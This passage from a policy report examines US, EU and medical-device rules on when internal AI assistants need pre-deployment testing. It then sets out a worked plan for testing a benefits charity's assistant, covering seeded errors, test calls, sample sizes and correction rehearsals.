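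Staff can report more reliably on their own working conditions. In the same survey, 84% said that senior managers put the quantity of staff output first, and 86% disagreed that their targets were set at the right level. Unhappy staff may be more likely to respond, but inspectors heard similar complaints in interviews. Staff with targets to meet have less time to check a summary against the transcript, even if the rules require it.

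Surveys can also uncover AI use that an organisation's own logs would miss. Fifteen percent of the decision-makers said they had used AI tools other than the two official ones. Some staff may not have admitted to breaking the rules, so 15 percent is probably a minimum. The inspectors found that staff had used Copilot and ChatGPT inappropriately in interviews and decision letters, although Copilot was not permitted for that work. Managers said they had dealt with these cases.

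## Which rules require a check before staff use a tool

The rules examined here require only certain internal tools to be tested before staff rely on them. The US government's rule applies based on how much a decision relies on the tool's output, while the European Union's AI Act and medical device rules apply largely based on what the maker intends the tool to do. A tool that only gives an employee information can fall outside all three.

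### The "principal basis" test in the United States

US federal agencies must follow OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum from the White House budget office better known as M-25-21. It requires safeguards for "high-impact" AI, which OMB defines as AI whose output "serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions" with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on such things as civil rights, health, safety or access to government services. An agency with a high-impact tool must do at least seven things:

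1. Test the tool before deployment. An agency that can't see inside the model can put questions to it and examine the answers.
2. Write an impact assessment and have it reviewed by someone in the agency who did not help develop the tool.
3. Monitor the tool in use, including changes to its data and to the way staff use it.
4. Train and assess the staff who act on its output.
5. Provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe.
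6. Offer people affected by AI-enabled decisions a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate.
7. Take feedback from users and the public, where appropriate.

The third practice could catch an outdated document if the agency counts its own guidance as part of the tool's data. The sixth would not help someone who never applied for a benefit, because that person has no decision to appeal. None of the seven practices requires the agency to tell people that staff used AI.

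It is unclear whether a tool that only informs staff is high-impact. OMB recognises that risks can arise when AI "merely informs" a decision, and when the people involved don't know how far AI influenced it. But the seven practices apply only if the tool meets the narrower "principal basis" test. According to a footnote, AI can be part of a process in a high-impact category, such as diagnosing patients or ruling on benefit claims, without being high-impact itself.

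An adviser on a federal benefits helpline might read out a savings limit from a retrieval assistant, with no other basis for the answer. Because the answer may determine whether the caller applies, giving it looks like an action with a significant effect on access to a benefit. The agency could argue that the helpline decides nothing because another office rules on applications, but a caller who is wrongly discouraged from applying never reaches that office.

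In August 2026 OPM, the federal personnel agency, explained how it interprets the test for hiring in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*. Under that interpretation, AI output is generally not a principal basis if an official "independently reviews supporting data, evaluates the decisional logic, and adopts" the result. Human oversight alone does not exempt a tool. According to Allwork.Space, a workplace news site, OPM also says a use can still be high-impact if officials simply ratify the AI's recommendation.

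Taken literally, this reading would make the helpline's assistant high-impact, because the adviser hasn't looked at the supporting data. But the reading is hard to apply before deployment, since it depends on how staff will behave. The Los Angeles caseworkers, for example, often followed wrong suggestions. An agency would need something like a seeded-error test to learn how independent its staff's review is, but it doesn't have to test if it assumes the review will be independent.

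In FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026), Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology objects that a tool can strongly influence an outcome and still escape the safeguards. In *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, Froude (2026) similarly criticizes the Department of Homeland Security for keeping tools out of the high-impact class because a human reviews their output. The memorandum partly supports Froude, because it allows a tool to be classed as high-impact even when a human oversees the decision.

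#### How agencies have classified their tools

Nextgov's *VA’s AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says* reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) classed 215 of its 367 AI uses as high-impact, but not the two general chat tools that worried its inspectors.

Other agencies have also made debatable choices. The examples below come from the VA inspectors and two FedScoop articles, *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* and *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026), which covers the Small Business Administration.

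| Agency | Tool | High-impact? |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Dedicated tool that drafts notes of appointments | Yes |
| Veterans Affairs | General chat tools that clinicians also use to draft notes | No |
| Energy | Copilot for Microsoft 365 at Oak Ridge National Laboratory | Yes, then changed to no |
| Energy | Tool at Los Alamos that searches documents for lessons learned | No |
| Small Business Administration | Model that flags loans as possibly fraudulent | No, according to managers; yes, according to the inspector general |

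The Energy Department stopped classifying Copilot as high-impact in its April 2026 inventory. Agencies had until 3 April to put the seven practices in place or stop using their high-impact tools, so the department may have reclassified Copilot to avoid those requirements. But Copilot at a research laboratory may well have no significant effect on anyone's rights or safety.

The VA inspectors judged that their use of Copilot Chat was not high-impact because they did not use AI as the principal basis for decisions. This seems right, as they checked its output. The same product can be low-risk in an inspector's office and high-impact in a clinic, so a single label for it will be wrong for some uses.

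Agencies can also avoid some of the seven practices for tools they accept are high-impact. A chief AI officer may waive a practice that would increase risk overall or seriously impede critical operations. Pilots of limited scale and duration are exempt, although agencies should still apply the practices where practicable. When possible, people who may interact with the AI must be able to opt out of a pilot. With an internal tool, only the staff interact with the AI, so the caller on the line doesn't get that choice.

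OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) covers language models more broadly. It requires agencies to give staff a way to report outputs that violate either of two principles, one of which is that models should answer factual questions truthfully. These reports could reveal some wrong answers, but only those that staff notice.

### Intended purpose in the European Union

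The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes its main duties on "high-risk" systems. These include systems intended for any use on a fixed list, such as helping public authorities assess eligibility for essential benefits or examine asylum claims. The provider, usually the maker, defines the intended purpose in its instructions, sales material and technical documents, so a general office assistant is unlikely to be high-risk as sold, even if benefits staff use it to decide claims.

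The Act partly addresses this problem. An organisation that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties, including the duty to assess the system before use. This works well when a benefits office deliberately turns a general model into an eligibility tool, but less well when 200 employees gradually start asking an office assistant about eligibility without anyone deciding to change its purpose.

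Article 6(3) of the EU AI Act exempts some systems whose purpose is on the Act's high-risk list. The exemption covers systems that perform narrow procedural tasks, improve work a human has already completed, check for departures from past decision patterns, or do preparatory tasks for an assessment. Searching and indexing files is a typical preparatory task, so the maker of a retrieval assistant for caseworkers can readily argue that it is exempt. But a system is never exempt if it profiles individuals or poses a significant risk of harm, including by materially influencing the outcome of a decision.

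The Home Office's interview summaries would be a hard case if Britain were in the EU. Condensing a transcript looks preparatory, but a summary that omits an arrest could change the result. As with the American test, nobody can say whether the exemption applies without knowing how staff use the output. The provider makes that judgement first. The European Union's amending *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) still requires the provider to document its reasons before release and to register the system, though with less information than before. National authorities can ask to see the assessment.

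Organisations that use a high-risk system ("deployers" in the Act) must follow the system's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months. Public bodies must also assess its effect on fundamental rights before first use. Deployers must tell people when a listed system helps make decisions about them. Many affected people would therefore get information that they would not get under the American memorandum.

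None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the amendments postponed them. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new date is 2 December 2027 for systems on the list and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products, and some older systems get a grace period. The European Union attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities.

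The AI Act's duty on staff knowledge also applies to ordinary AI office assistants, but the amendments weakened it. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient "AI literacy", and now have to take measures to support its development. For some systems, the Act also requires that people be told they are dealing with AI, but this protects only those who deal with the system directly. The adviser would therefore know that AI was involved, but the caller might not.

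The Act defines a serious incident as a malfunction or other incident that leads, directly or indirectly, to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. Providers of high-risk systems must report such incidents to the authorities, but a general assistant outside that class could contribute to a death without triggering this duty. A lost benefit payment might not be serious enough to count, even if the system is high-risk.

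### Medical devices

Medical-device regulators have dealt with indirect harm for much longer. A faulty blood test rarely injures anyone physically, but it can harm a patient whose doctor relies on the result. European guidance on incident reporting calls this indirect harm, which includes harm from a medical decision, or from action taken or not taken, based on information from a device. Typical examples are delayed diagnosis and inappropriate treatment.

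Under the EU's 2017 medical-device regulation, a manufacturer must report a serious incident if a causal link with its device is at least reasonably possible. An incident is serious if it led, or might have led, directly or indirectly, to a death, a serious decline in someone's health or a serious threat to public health. A manufacturer may therefore have to report a dangerous wrong result even if a doctor caught it in time. Reports are generally due within 15 days, or sooner for the most serious cases.

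A general assistant usually falls outside these rules, because software is a medical device only if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosis or treatment. One VA leader told the VA Office of Inspector General that the department's chat tools are "not purpose-built as clinical solutions". In Europe, a manufacturer could keep a tool outside device law by describing it that way, even if doctors used it to choose treatments. If a patient goes without statins because of a wrong heart-risk score, the harm is the same whether the score came from a medical calculator or a general chatbot, but only the calculator's manufacturer would have to report it.

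### Who is answerable

In Britain and the United States, an employer is generally liable for careless mistakes that employees make in the course of their work. This applies to an employee who repeats a tool's wrong answer much as it does to one who repeats an error from a manual. A client who sues would usually still have to show that the employer owed a duty of care, that someone was careless and that the advice caused the loss. The employer could argue that the employee reasonably trusted an approved tool, and the client could reply that approving the tool without testing it was careless. If the client wins, the employer may be able to recover some of the money from the tool's supplier, depending on the contract.

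It can be harder to hold public bodies to their employees' advice. Charles Richmond, a retired Navy welder, asked a Navy personnel office how much he could earn without losing his disability pension. The employee gave him a rule that Congress had replaced four years earlier, along with an official information sheet that repeated it. Richmond took on extra work and lost six months of payments. In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), the US Supreme Court ruled that the government did not have to make up the loss, because Congress had not authorised the payments.

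Richmond had the sheet of paper, but someone misadvised with the help of an AI tool may never learn that it was involved, and the records may not survive. Using an AI platform does not in itself create a federal record under the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (reported in August by Graham, 2026, in *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records*). A log that an employee keeps only for convenience is probably a personal file. If the employee relied on an answer in a decision, it may be a record. But some of these records are "transitory" and agencies can destroy them when they no longer need them, so a caller who discovers the mistake a year later may have no records to request.

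Even formal assessments can be hard to obtain. PEER's *Groups Appeal EPA’s Refusal to Release Impact Assessments* (2026) describes how two campaign groups challenged the US Environmental Protection Agency's refusal to release its assessments of high-impact AI tools.

### Light rules or rules based on use

The case for light rules is that most uses of an office assistant can't seriously hurt anyone, and that delay also harms people. OPM's *Hey Siri Hire a Federal Employee* argues that inaction does harm when federal hiring takes 87 days on average. It adds that an employee who tries something new risks blame, while others get most of the benefit. OMB likewise wants safeguards proportionate to the risk and tells agencies to remove unnecessary bureaucracy. The argument also applies outside hiring. Clinicians in Nairobi made fewer errors with an internal tool, so a year of paperwork before its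 launch would have left some patients worse off.

But this is mainly an argument against testing every use, and an agency could still strictly test a few. It could class a tool by what staff do with it and apply the safeguards only to uses that could cause serious harm. OPM reminds agencies that a high-impact designation "is not a prohibition on adoption". VA's planned guidance on clinical uses of its chat tools takes a similar approach.

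Those uses are hard to identify because an employee can put a general assistant to a new use by typing a new kind of question. An organisation would have to review a sample of employees' questions regularly, which costs money and raises privacy concerns. Classifying the tool by what the review finds still seems better than relying on the maker's description or assuming that staff will check everything. The advice charity could then let staff use its assistant to reword emails without a formal test, but would have to test it before they used it to answer questions about savings limits.

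## How to test the whole route before deployment

Before designing that test, the charity can estimate how many clients the assistant's mistakes would seriously harm each month:

harmful cases = answers × share wrong × share acted on × share missed by later checks × share that cause serious harm

As an invented example, suppose that staff get 10,000 answers a month from the tool and 10% of them are wrong. Staff act on 70% of the wrong answers, later checks miss half of those, and 2% of the mistakes that get through cause serious harm:

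10,000 × 0.10 × 0.70 × 0.50 × 0.02 = 7 cases a month

Halving any one factor cuts the result to 3.5, but each way of doing so has a different side effect.

| Factor | Halved to | One way to halve it | Likely side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 5,000 | Allow the tool for fewer kinds of question | Staff lose its help on the rest |
| Share wrong | 5% | Correct the source documents | The remaining errors may be harder to spot |
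| Share acted on | 35% | Tell staff to verify answers | Calls take longer, and staff may reject right answers |
| Share missed by checks | 25% | Have supervisors review more answers | Clients wait longer |
| Share causing serious harm | 1% | Keep the tool away from questions about deadlines | Staff lose help where a mistake costs most |

The formula is exact only if the charity measures each share among the cases that got past the previous step. Shares from separate studies can mislead, because supervisors often miss the same mistakes that staff miss. Suppose half of the 1,000 wrong answers are obvious and half are plausible. Staff act on 50% of the obvious ones and 90% of the plausible ones, checks miss 20% and 80% of those, and 0.5% and 3.5% of the missed ones lead to serious harm. The averages are still 70%, 50% and 2%, but the total is now about 13 cases a month, nearly all from plausible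 answers.

### The comparison with unaided staff

The seven cases a month leave out the harm from right answers that staff reject. If staff replace 5% of the 9,000 right answers with wrong ones of their own, they add 4.5 cases, for a total of 11.5. Suppose the same staff would answer 12% of the questions wrongly without the tool. With the same checks and the same risk of serious harm, that would lead to 12 cases a month, so the tool would prevent only half a case a month.

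Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) show in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* how a comparison with past work can mislead. They built a tool for Colorado's unemployment insurance office that drafts follow-up questions for claimants and employers. Eight adjudicators worked on 200 past claims, using the tool in alternate weeks, and quality reviewers compared the drafts without knowing how staff had produced them.

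The eight adjudicators' drafts were no better on average with the tool than without it, and took only four seconds less to write. Yet all eight called the tool useful, and reviewers preferred its unedited drafts to the questions the office had originally sent, by 54% to 31%, although there were only 90 comparisons and the gap could be chance. An agency that looked only at those two results would probably have bought the tool. The adjudicators' unaided drafts also beat the originals, by 56% to 26%, perhaps because these adjudicators were unusually experienced, had more time than usual, or took extra care knowing they were in a trial.

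### Six tests

The six tests below start with the tool and its documents and end with the person on the telephone. None of them lets the tool's answer reach a real client.

#### Map who acts on the answer

The charity first needs to know who uses the tool's answers and whom those answers affect. One method engineers use for this kind of mapping is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) divides it into four steps: define the purpose of the analysis, model the control structure, identify unsafe control actions and identify loss scenarios. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains these steps with the example of an aircraft's brakes, but the same steps also work for a savings limit.

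In the first step, the charity names a loss, such as a client going without a benefit, and a hazard that could lead to it, such as a client using an outdated rule to decide whether to claim. A search that returns an old page is a cause of the hazard and belongs in a later step. Separating hazards from their causes stops the analysts from looking only for technical faults.

The second step is to draw a diagram of who directs whom and what information comes back. The benefits department sets the rule, the charity's guidance team writes the page, the assistant bases its answers on that page, and the adviser advises the client. The diagram may show where feedback is missing. For example, when a client doesn't apply, nothing alerts the adviser, the guidance team or the department.

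In the third step, they take each action in the drawing and consider four ways in which it could be unsafe.

| Way an action can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody takes it when it is needed | The adviser doesn't tell an eligible client to claim |
| Somebody takes it when it does harm | The adviser tells an eligible client not to claim |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | The adviser gives the right limit after the claim deadline |
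| It stops too soon or goes on too long | The guidance team keeps last year's page in use |

In the last step, they work out how each unsafe action could happen. The adviser might quote the old limit because the assistant found an outdated page, because a training assistant taught it, or because a colleague pasted it into a shared file. Each explanation becomes a case for the later tests. Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to assume the worst case, so the charity can't drop an unsafe action from the list because a supervisor would probably catch it.

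The measure of success is the share of these scenarios that have both a test and a named person responsible for preventing them. The method doesn't estimate how likely any scenario is. It can also miss uses that no participant has thought of, so advisers and former clients should take part alongside managers.

#### Swap in bad documents

Next, testers connect a copy of the assistant to altered versions of the charity's guidance. They might choose 60 rules and ask about each one five times:

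- with only the current page
- with the current page and last year's page
- with only last year's page
- with no page on the subject
- with two current pages that contradict each other

The assistant should give the current rule in the first two conditions, at least warn that the page is old in the third, and decline to answer in the fourth. In the fifth, it should show the conflict and refer the adviser to a colleague. Testers count right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately for each condition, since an overall score could hide the fact that a tool fails whenever an old page is present. They should also change a current page and measure how long the old rule keeps appearing in answers.

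The questions should be in advisers' own words, because a tester who has just read the page tends to copy its vocabulary. Even so, this test covers only the faults that testers thought to plant.

#### Show staff known errors

In the seeded-error test, the charity's own advisers answer questions about closed or invented cases, some with the tool and some without it. Because no live claim is at stake, testers can leave in the kind of bad answers that the Home Office had to remove from its pilot.

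An office can make its test more realistic than the one by Gosciak and colleagues. It can let advisers type their own questions into the copy of the assistant, and plant outdated pages to produce the errors.

Testers record how often staff are right when they work without the tool, when the tool gives them a right answer, and when it gives them a wrong one. They can use these figures to work out how accurate the tool must be to help. In a small office, differences between advisers can hide the tool's effect, so each adviser should work both with and without it, as the adjudicators did in Colorado.

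It is difficult to choose what share of the answers should be wrong. If one in ten is wrong, as in the estimate, an adviser who sees 20 answers sees only two errors. Raising the share to a quarter produces more data but may make staff more wary. Testers should give everyone the correct answers afterwards so that nobody relies on a planted error at work.

#### Run the tool silently

In silent running, the assistant answers real questions during normal work, but advisers don't see its answers. The questions could be the ones advisers type into the charity's existing search page. Reviewers later compare the assistant's answers with what the advisers told clients, without knowing which is which.

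The test measures how often the tool gets the questions staff actually ask wrong, and how often unaided staff do under normal pressure. Reviewers have to check both sets of answers against the official rules, because the charity's own guidance may have caused the mistake. When they find that an adviser has misinformed a client, the charity should ring the client back, so it needs to set aside time for those calls.

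Silent running can't show what staff would do with the answers. *Experimenting with generative AI to support delivery officers at DfE*, from the digital agency dxw, describes a bolder approach at England's Department for Education, where a central team of experts answers questions from regional officers. dxw first had officers comment on an assistant's answers to old queries. It then improved the assistant and asked officers to use it on new queries for two weeks and keep a diary. The diaries showed where the tool saved time, but not which mistakes officers missed. In the trial, the assistant was useful for finding passages in national guidance but poor at questions that depended on local circumstances.

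#### Make test calls

Auditors then ring advisers and pose as clients, as GAO did with Medicare's call centres. Only half of the advisers have the tool. Each caller has a card of personal details and reveals one of them, such as a joint savings account, only if the adviser asks.

The score should depend on what the caller would do next. Misstating the savings limit by £50 does no harm if the adviser still tells an eligible caller to claim. But the caller may lose the benefit if the adviser forgets to mention the deadline, even if the adviser quotes every rule correctly.

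Test calls are slow, and testers need to match each one with the tool's logs to find the cause of a wrong reply. Before deployment, the calls also have to go to a separate line, where advisers know that every caller is an auditor. After launch, the charity can mix test calls with ordinary ones if it has told staff that it does this.

#### Rehearse a correction

The last test checks whether the charity can find and help clients it has already misinformed. Testers plant an old savings limit on the separate line and let advisers repeat it to, say, 40 auditors. A few days later, the testers report the mistake to the charity, which has to work out who heard it, contact those people, correct the page and find any copies that staff have saved.

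The testers have a list of all 40 callers, so they can measure what share of them the charity finds and how long it takes. A real correction would be harder, because the callers in this test are auditors, who answer their phones and have no lost benefits to restore.

### How many cases are enough

Suppose a test has *n* independent cases and none fails. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper 95% limit of about 3/*n*.

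| Clean cases | Failure rate the test can't rule out |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 270 | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The Home Office's policy search pilot covered 270 cases. Even if reviewers had checked every case and found no failures, they couldn't have ruled out a failure rate of 1.1%. In a service that gives 10,000 answers a month, that rate would mean 110 failures a month.

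Cases that share an adviser or a source page are not fully independent, so they provide less evidence. Suppose 27 advisers handle ten cases each, and any two results from the same adviser have a correlation of 0.1. The 270 cases are then equivalent to about 270 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.1) = 142 independent ones, and the limit rises to 2.1%. If all 270 cases concern the same page, the test provides almost no evidence about errors on other pages, however many advisers take part.

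It also helps to test each link separately. Seven serious cases in 10,000 answers is a rate of 0.07%, and by the same rule a charity would need about 4,300 cases without serious harm to show directly that the true rate is lower. The shares for the separate links are mostly much larger, so they are easier to measure. If staff act on 70 out of 100 wrong answers in a test, the true share is probably between 60% and 78%. But no test on safe cases can measure the share of mistakes that cause serious harm, so the charity has to rely on experts' judgement for that link and should choose a cautious figure.

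Small improvements over unaided staff are also hard to detect. A test needs about 3,800 cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in wrong answers from 12% to 10%, but only about 350 in each group for a fall from 12% to 6%.

### A plan for one benefits assistant

The figures in this example are invented. A charity with 60 advisers expects its assistant to answer 10,000 questions a month. It sorts the questions into three types and sets a threshold for each before seeing any results.

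| Question type | Likely cost of a bad mistake | Condition for deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Forms and opening hours | A wasted journey | Staff misinform no more clients with the tool than without it |
| Evidence and procedure | A late or rejected claim | Staff misinform fewer clients, by more than chance could explain, and the charity can trace nine in ten callers within five working days |
| Eligibility and deadlines | Months of lost benefit | The same, and the assistant gives the current rule in 95% of trials with both old and new pages |

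Each adviser then answers 40 test questions, 20 without the tool and 20 with it. The tool is wrong on five of the 20. This gives 400 cases of each type without the tool, 300 with a right answer from it and 100 with a wrong one. Silent running on another 400 real questions of each type measures how often the tool is right in normal use. Combining the two produces these results:

| | Forms and opening hours | Evidence and procedure | Eligibility and deadlines |
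|---|---|---|---|
| Questions a month | 5,000 | 3,500 | 1,500 |
| Tool right | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Staff right without the tool | 92% | 85% | 90% |
| Staff right when the tool is right | 99% | 96% | 95% |
| Staff right when the tool is wrong | 50% | 40% | 25% |
| Clients misinformed without the tool | 400 | 525 | 150 |
| Clients misinformed with the tool | 148 | 316 | 180 |

The assistant reduces the total number of misinformed clients from 1,075 a month to 644, but 30 more clients a month get wrong answers about eligibility and deadlines, where mistakes do the most harm. Advisers already know these rules well, so the tool would start to help them only at 93% accuracy, and it is 90% accurate.

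The test is too small to establish that the tool does harm on eligibility questions. The 95% interval runs from about two percentage points fewer misinformed clients to six points more. The tool still fails on these questions because the charity's threshold requires evidence of improvement. On questions about evidence and procedure, the interval runs from about 1.5 to 10 points fewer misinformed clients, so the tool passes.

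In the rehearsal, the charity finds 31 of the 40 misinformed callers within five days, because advisers recorded no name or number for the other nine. It changes the call record so that advisers save a contact number and a link to each answer they use. When it repeats the exercise, it finds 38.

The charity makes a different decision for each type of question:

- **Deploy** the assistant for forms and opening hours at once, and for evidence and procedure after the second rehearsal.
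- **Restrict** it on eligibility and deadlines. The assistant shows the current official passage with its date and doesn't write an answer. Gosciak and colleagues go further and suggest that caseworkers perhaps shouldn't use a chatbot at all for such consequential questions.
- **Stop** using it for a subject if nobody will take responsibility for keeping the pages current, whatever the accuracy scores.

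The restriction works only if the assistant recognises eligibility questions. "Which form does she need now that her son has moved in?" sounds like a question about paperwork, but the son's income may end her claim. The charity tries 300 disguised questions like this one, and the assistant recognises them all. By the 3/*n* rule, it could still miss up to 1%, or 15 of the 1,500 eligibility questions each month. The charity therefore includes disguised questions in the test calls it makes after launch.

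### Frameworks that come close

#### NIST's ARIA programme

The *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024), from NIST's Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme, sets out three levels of evaluation: model testing to confirm what a tool can do, red teaming to put it under stress, and field testing to see how people use it. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, describes the pilot, in which five organisations submitted seven applications. The tasks were to discuss a television series without spoilers, plan a meal and plan a trip.

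Prepared prompts and field testing can give very different results. In examples published by NIST (2025), where 10 is the highest risk, a television assistant scored 2.3 on prepared prompts and 4.3 with field testers, while a meal planner scored 6.3 and 2.8. The two levels of testing don't use exactly the same measures, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that prepared prompts alone could make a tool look safer or riskier than it is in use.

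Field testers also rated how likely they were to cook the recommended meal or take the recommended trip. These ratings are close to the "share acted on" in the estimate, though intentions are weaker evidence than actions. The pilot didn't test effects on anyone beyond the person using the tool. For example, one prepared prompt asked for a recipe for a patient with coeliac disease, but nobody tested what a cook would have served the patient.

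NIST released a planning manual for ARIA-style evaluations in September 2026. NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) proposes a four-stage method for building a custom assessment, which an organisation could use to design a test that includes clients.

#### NHS clinical safety standards

England's National Health Service (NHS) has software standards that focus on harm to patients, who may never use the software themselves. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers and DCB0160 to the organisations that deploy their systems. According to NHS England's *Clinical risk management*, DCB0160 covers a system's deployment, use, maintenance and decommissioning. Under these standards, an organisation keeps a hazard log and writes a safety case, which is an evidence-backed argument that the system is safe enough for its intended use. The choice of tests is left largely to the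 organisation.

NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* acknowledges that the standards don't adequately address AI. Focus groups also wanted stronger monitoring after launch and clearer consequences for organisations that don't comply. Health bodies must currently "have regard to" the standards, but recent changes in the law allow future versions to be binding.

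Compliance is poor. BMJ Group's *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation* reports on a survey of NHS organisations that used a total of 14,848 digital technologies. Only 17% were fully assured, and 70% had no documented safety assurance. A technology without this documentation isn't necessarily dangerous, but the organisation can't show that anyone checked it.

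#### Human-interaction evaluations

Human-interaction evaluations put people and a tool together on a set task and measure the result. The Los Angeles and Colorado experiments both did this, but neither followed the answer through to a client.

The charity could combine these three approaches, using a safety case to identify the possible harms to clients, an ARIA-style evaluation to test the tool, and a human-interaction evaluation to measure how staff use it. It would still have to add test calls and a rehearsed correction.

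### Cost, realism and change

#### The cost of testing

The 2,400 staff cases in the invented plan take 200 hours at five minutes per question, and reviewing the silent run takes another 100. Together that is about eight weeks' work for one person, not counting the time to design questions and make test calls. Magesh and colleagues write that their evaluation placed a real burden on the Colorado office, whose backlog limited how many adjudicators could take part. The NHS has a similar shortage. BMJ Group reports an average of about one full-time clinical safety officer per organisation, and many of these officers fit the role around other duties.

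Delaying release can also harm clients. With the restriction on eligibility questions, the hypothetical assistant would prevent about 460 clients a month from getting wrong answers, so two extra months of testing would leave more than 900 people misinformed. This is a good reason to test the low-risk questions first and release the tool for those while the other tests continue.

A charity with six advisers can't run a trial of this size. It could still map the harms, test the tool on its 20 most common questions using old pages, and rehearse one correction. A supervisor could then approve every answer about eligibility. Charities that use the same tool and guidance could share one staff experiment, but each would need its own rehearsal because their client records differ.

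#### Artificial conditions

Staff may behave differently when they know they are in a test. The Colorado adjudicators' unaided drafts were better than the office's past work, so a trial may understate how much a tool would help a tired employee with a backlog. It may also overstate how carefully that employee would check the tool's output. Timed cases and interruptions make a test more realistic but can't remove the problem.

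Magesh and colleagues recommend introducing a tool in stages and continuing to evaluate it. An organisation could give the tool to a few randomly chosen teams and make the same test calls to every team. If advisers with the tool do much worse on ordinary working days than they did in the experiment, the organisation can withdraw it before most clients are exposed.

#### Tools that change after the test

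A test result applies only to the combination of model, instructions, documents and screen design that was tested. A supplier may replace the model, or the guidance team may rewrite a page, soon after the test. NHS England cites the shift to continuous small updates as one reason for reviewing its standards.

Repeating every test after every change would be impractical, so the charity should match the test to the change. It can rerun a fixed set of several hundred questions automatically whenever the supplier updates the model or someone edits the documents. It should keep some questions secret from the supplier and replace them regularly, so that nobody can tune the tool to pass. It should run another seeded-error test after a change to the screen design or writing style, because either could change how much staff rely on the tool even if its accuracy stays the same.

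The answer can also become wrong when nothing in the office has changed. If the government raises the savings limit, the assistant will still pass the old test by giving the outdated answer. Someone has to watch for changes in the official rules, then update the expected answers and rerun the affected questions the same day.
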